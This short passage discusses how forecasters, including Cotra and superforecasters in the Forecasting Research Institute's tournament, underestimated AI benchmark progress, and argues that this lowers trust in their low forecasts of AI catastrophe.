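Other forecasters have underestimated AI. Cotra decided within about two months that her January 2026 forecast for METR's time horizon was much too low. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a similar result from a September 2025 follow-up to the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament. Superforecasters in the earlier tournament had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. This error is a reason to trust their low forecasts for catastrophe less, though it doesn't show that those forecasts were wrong.
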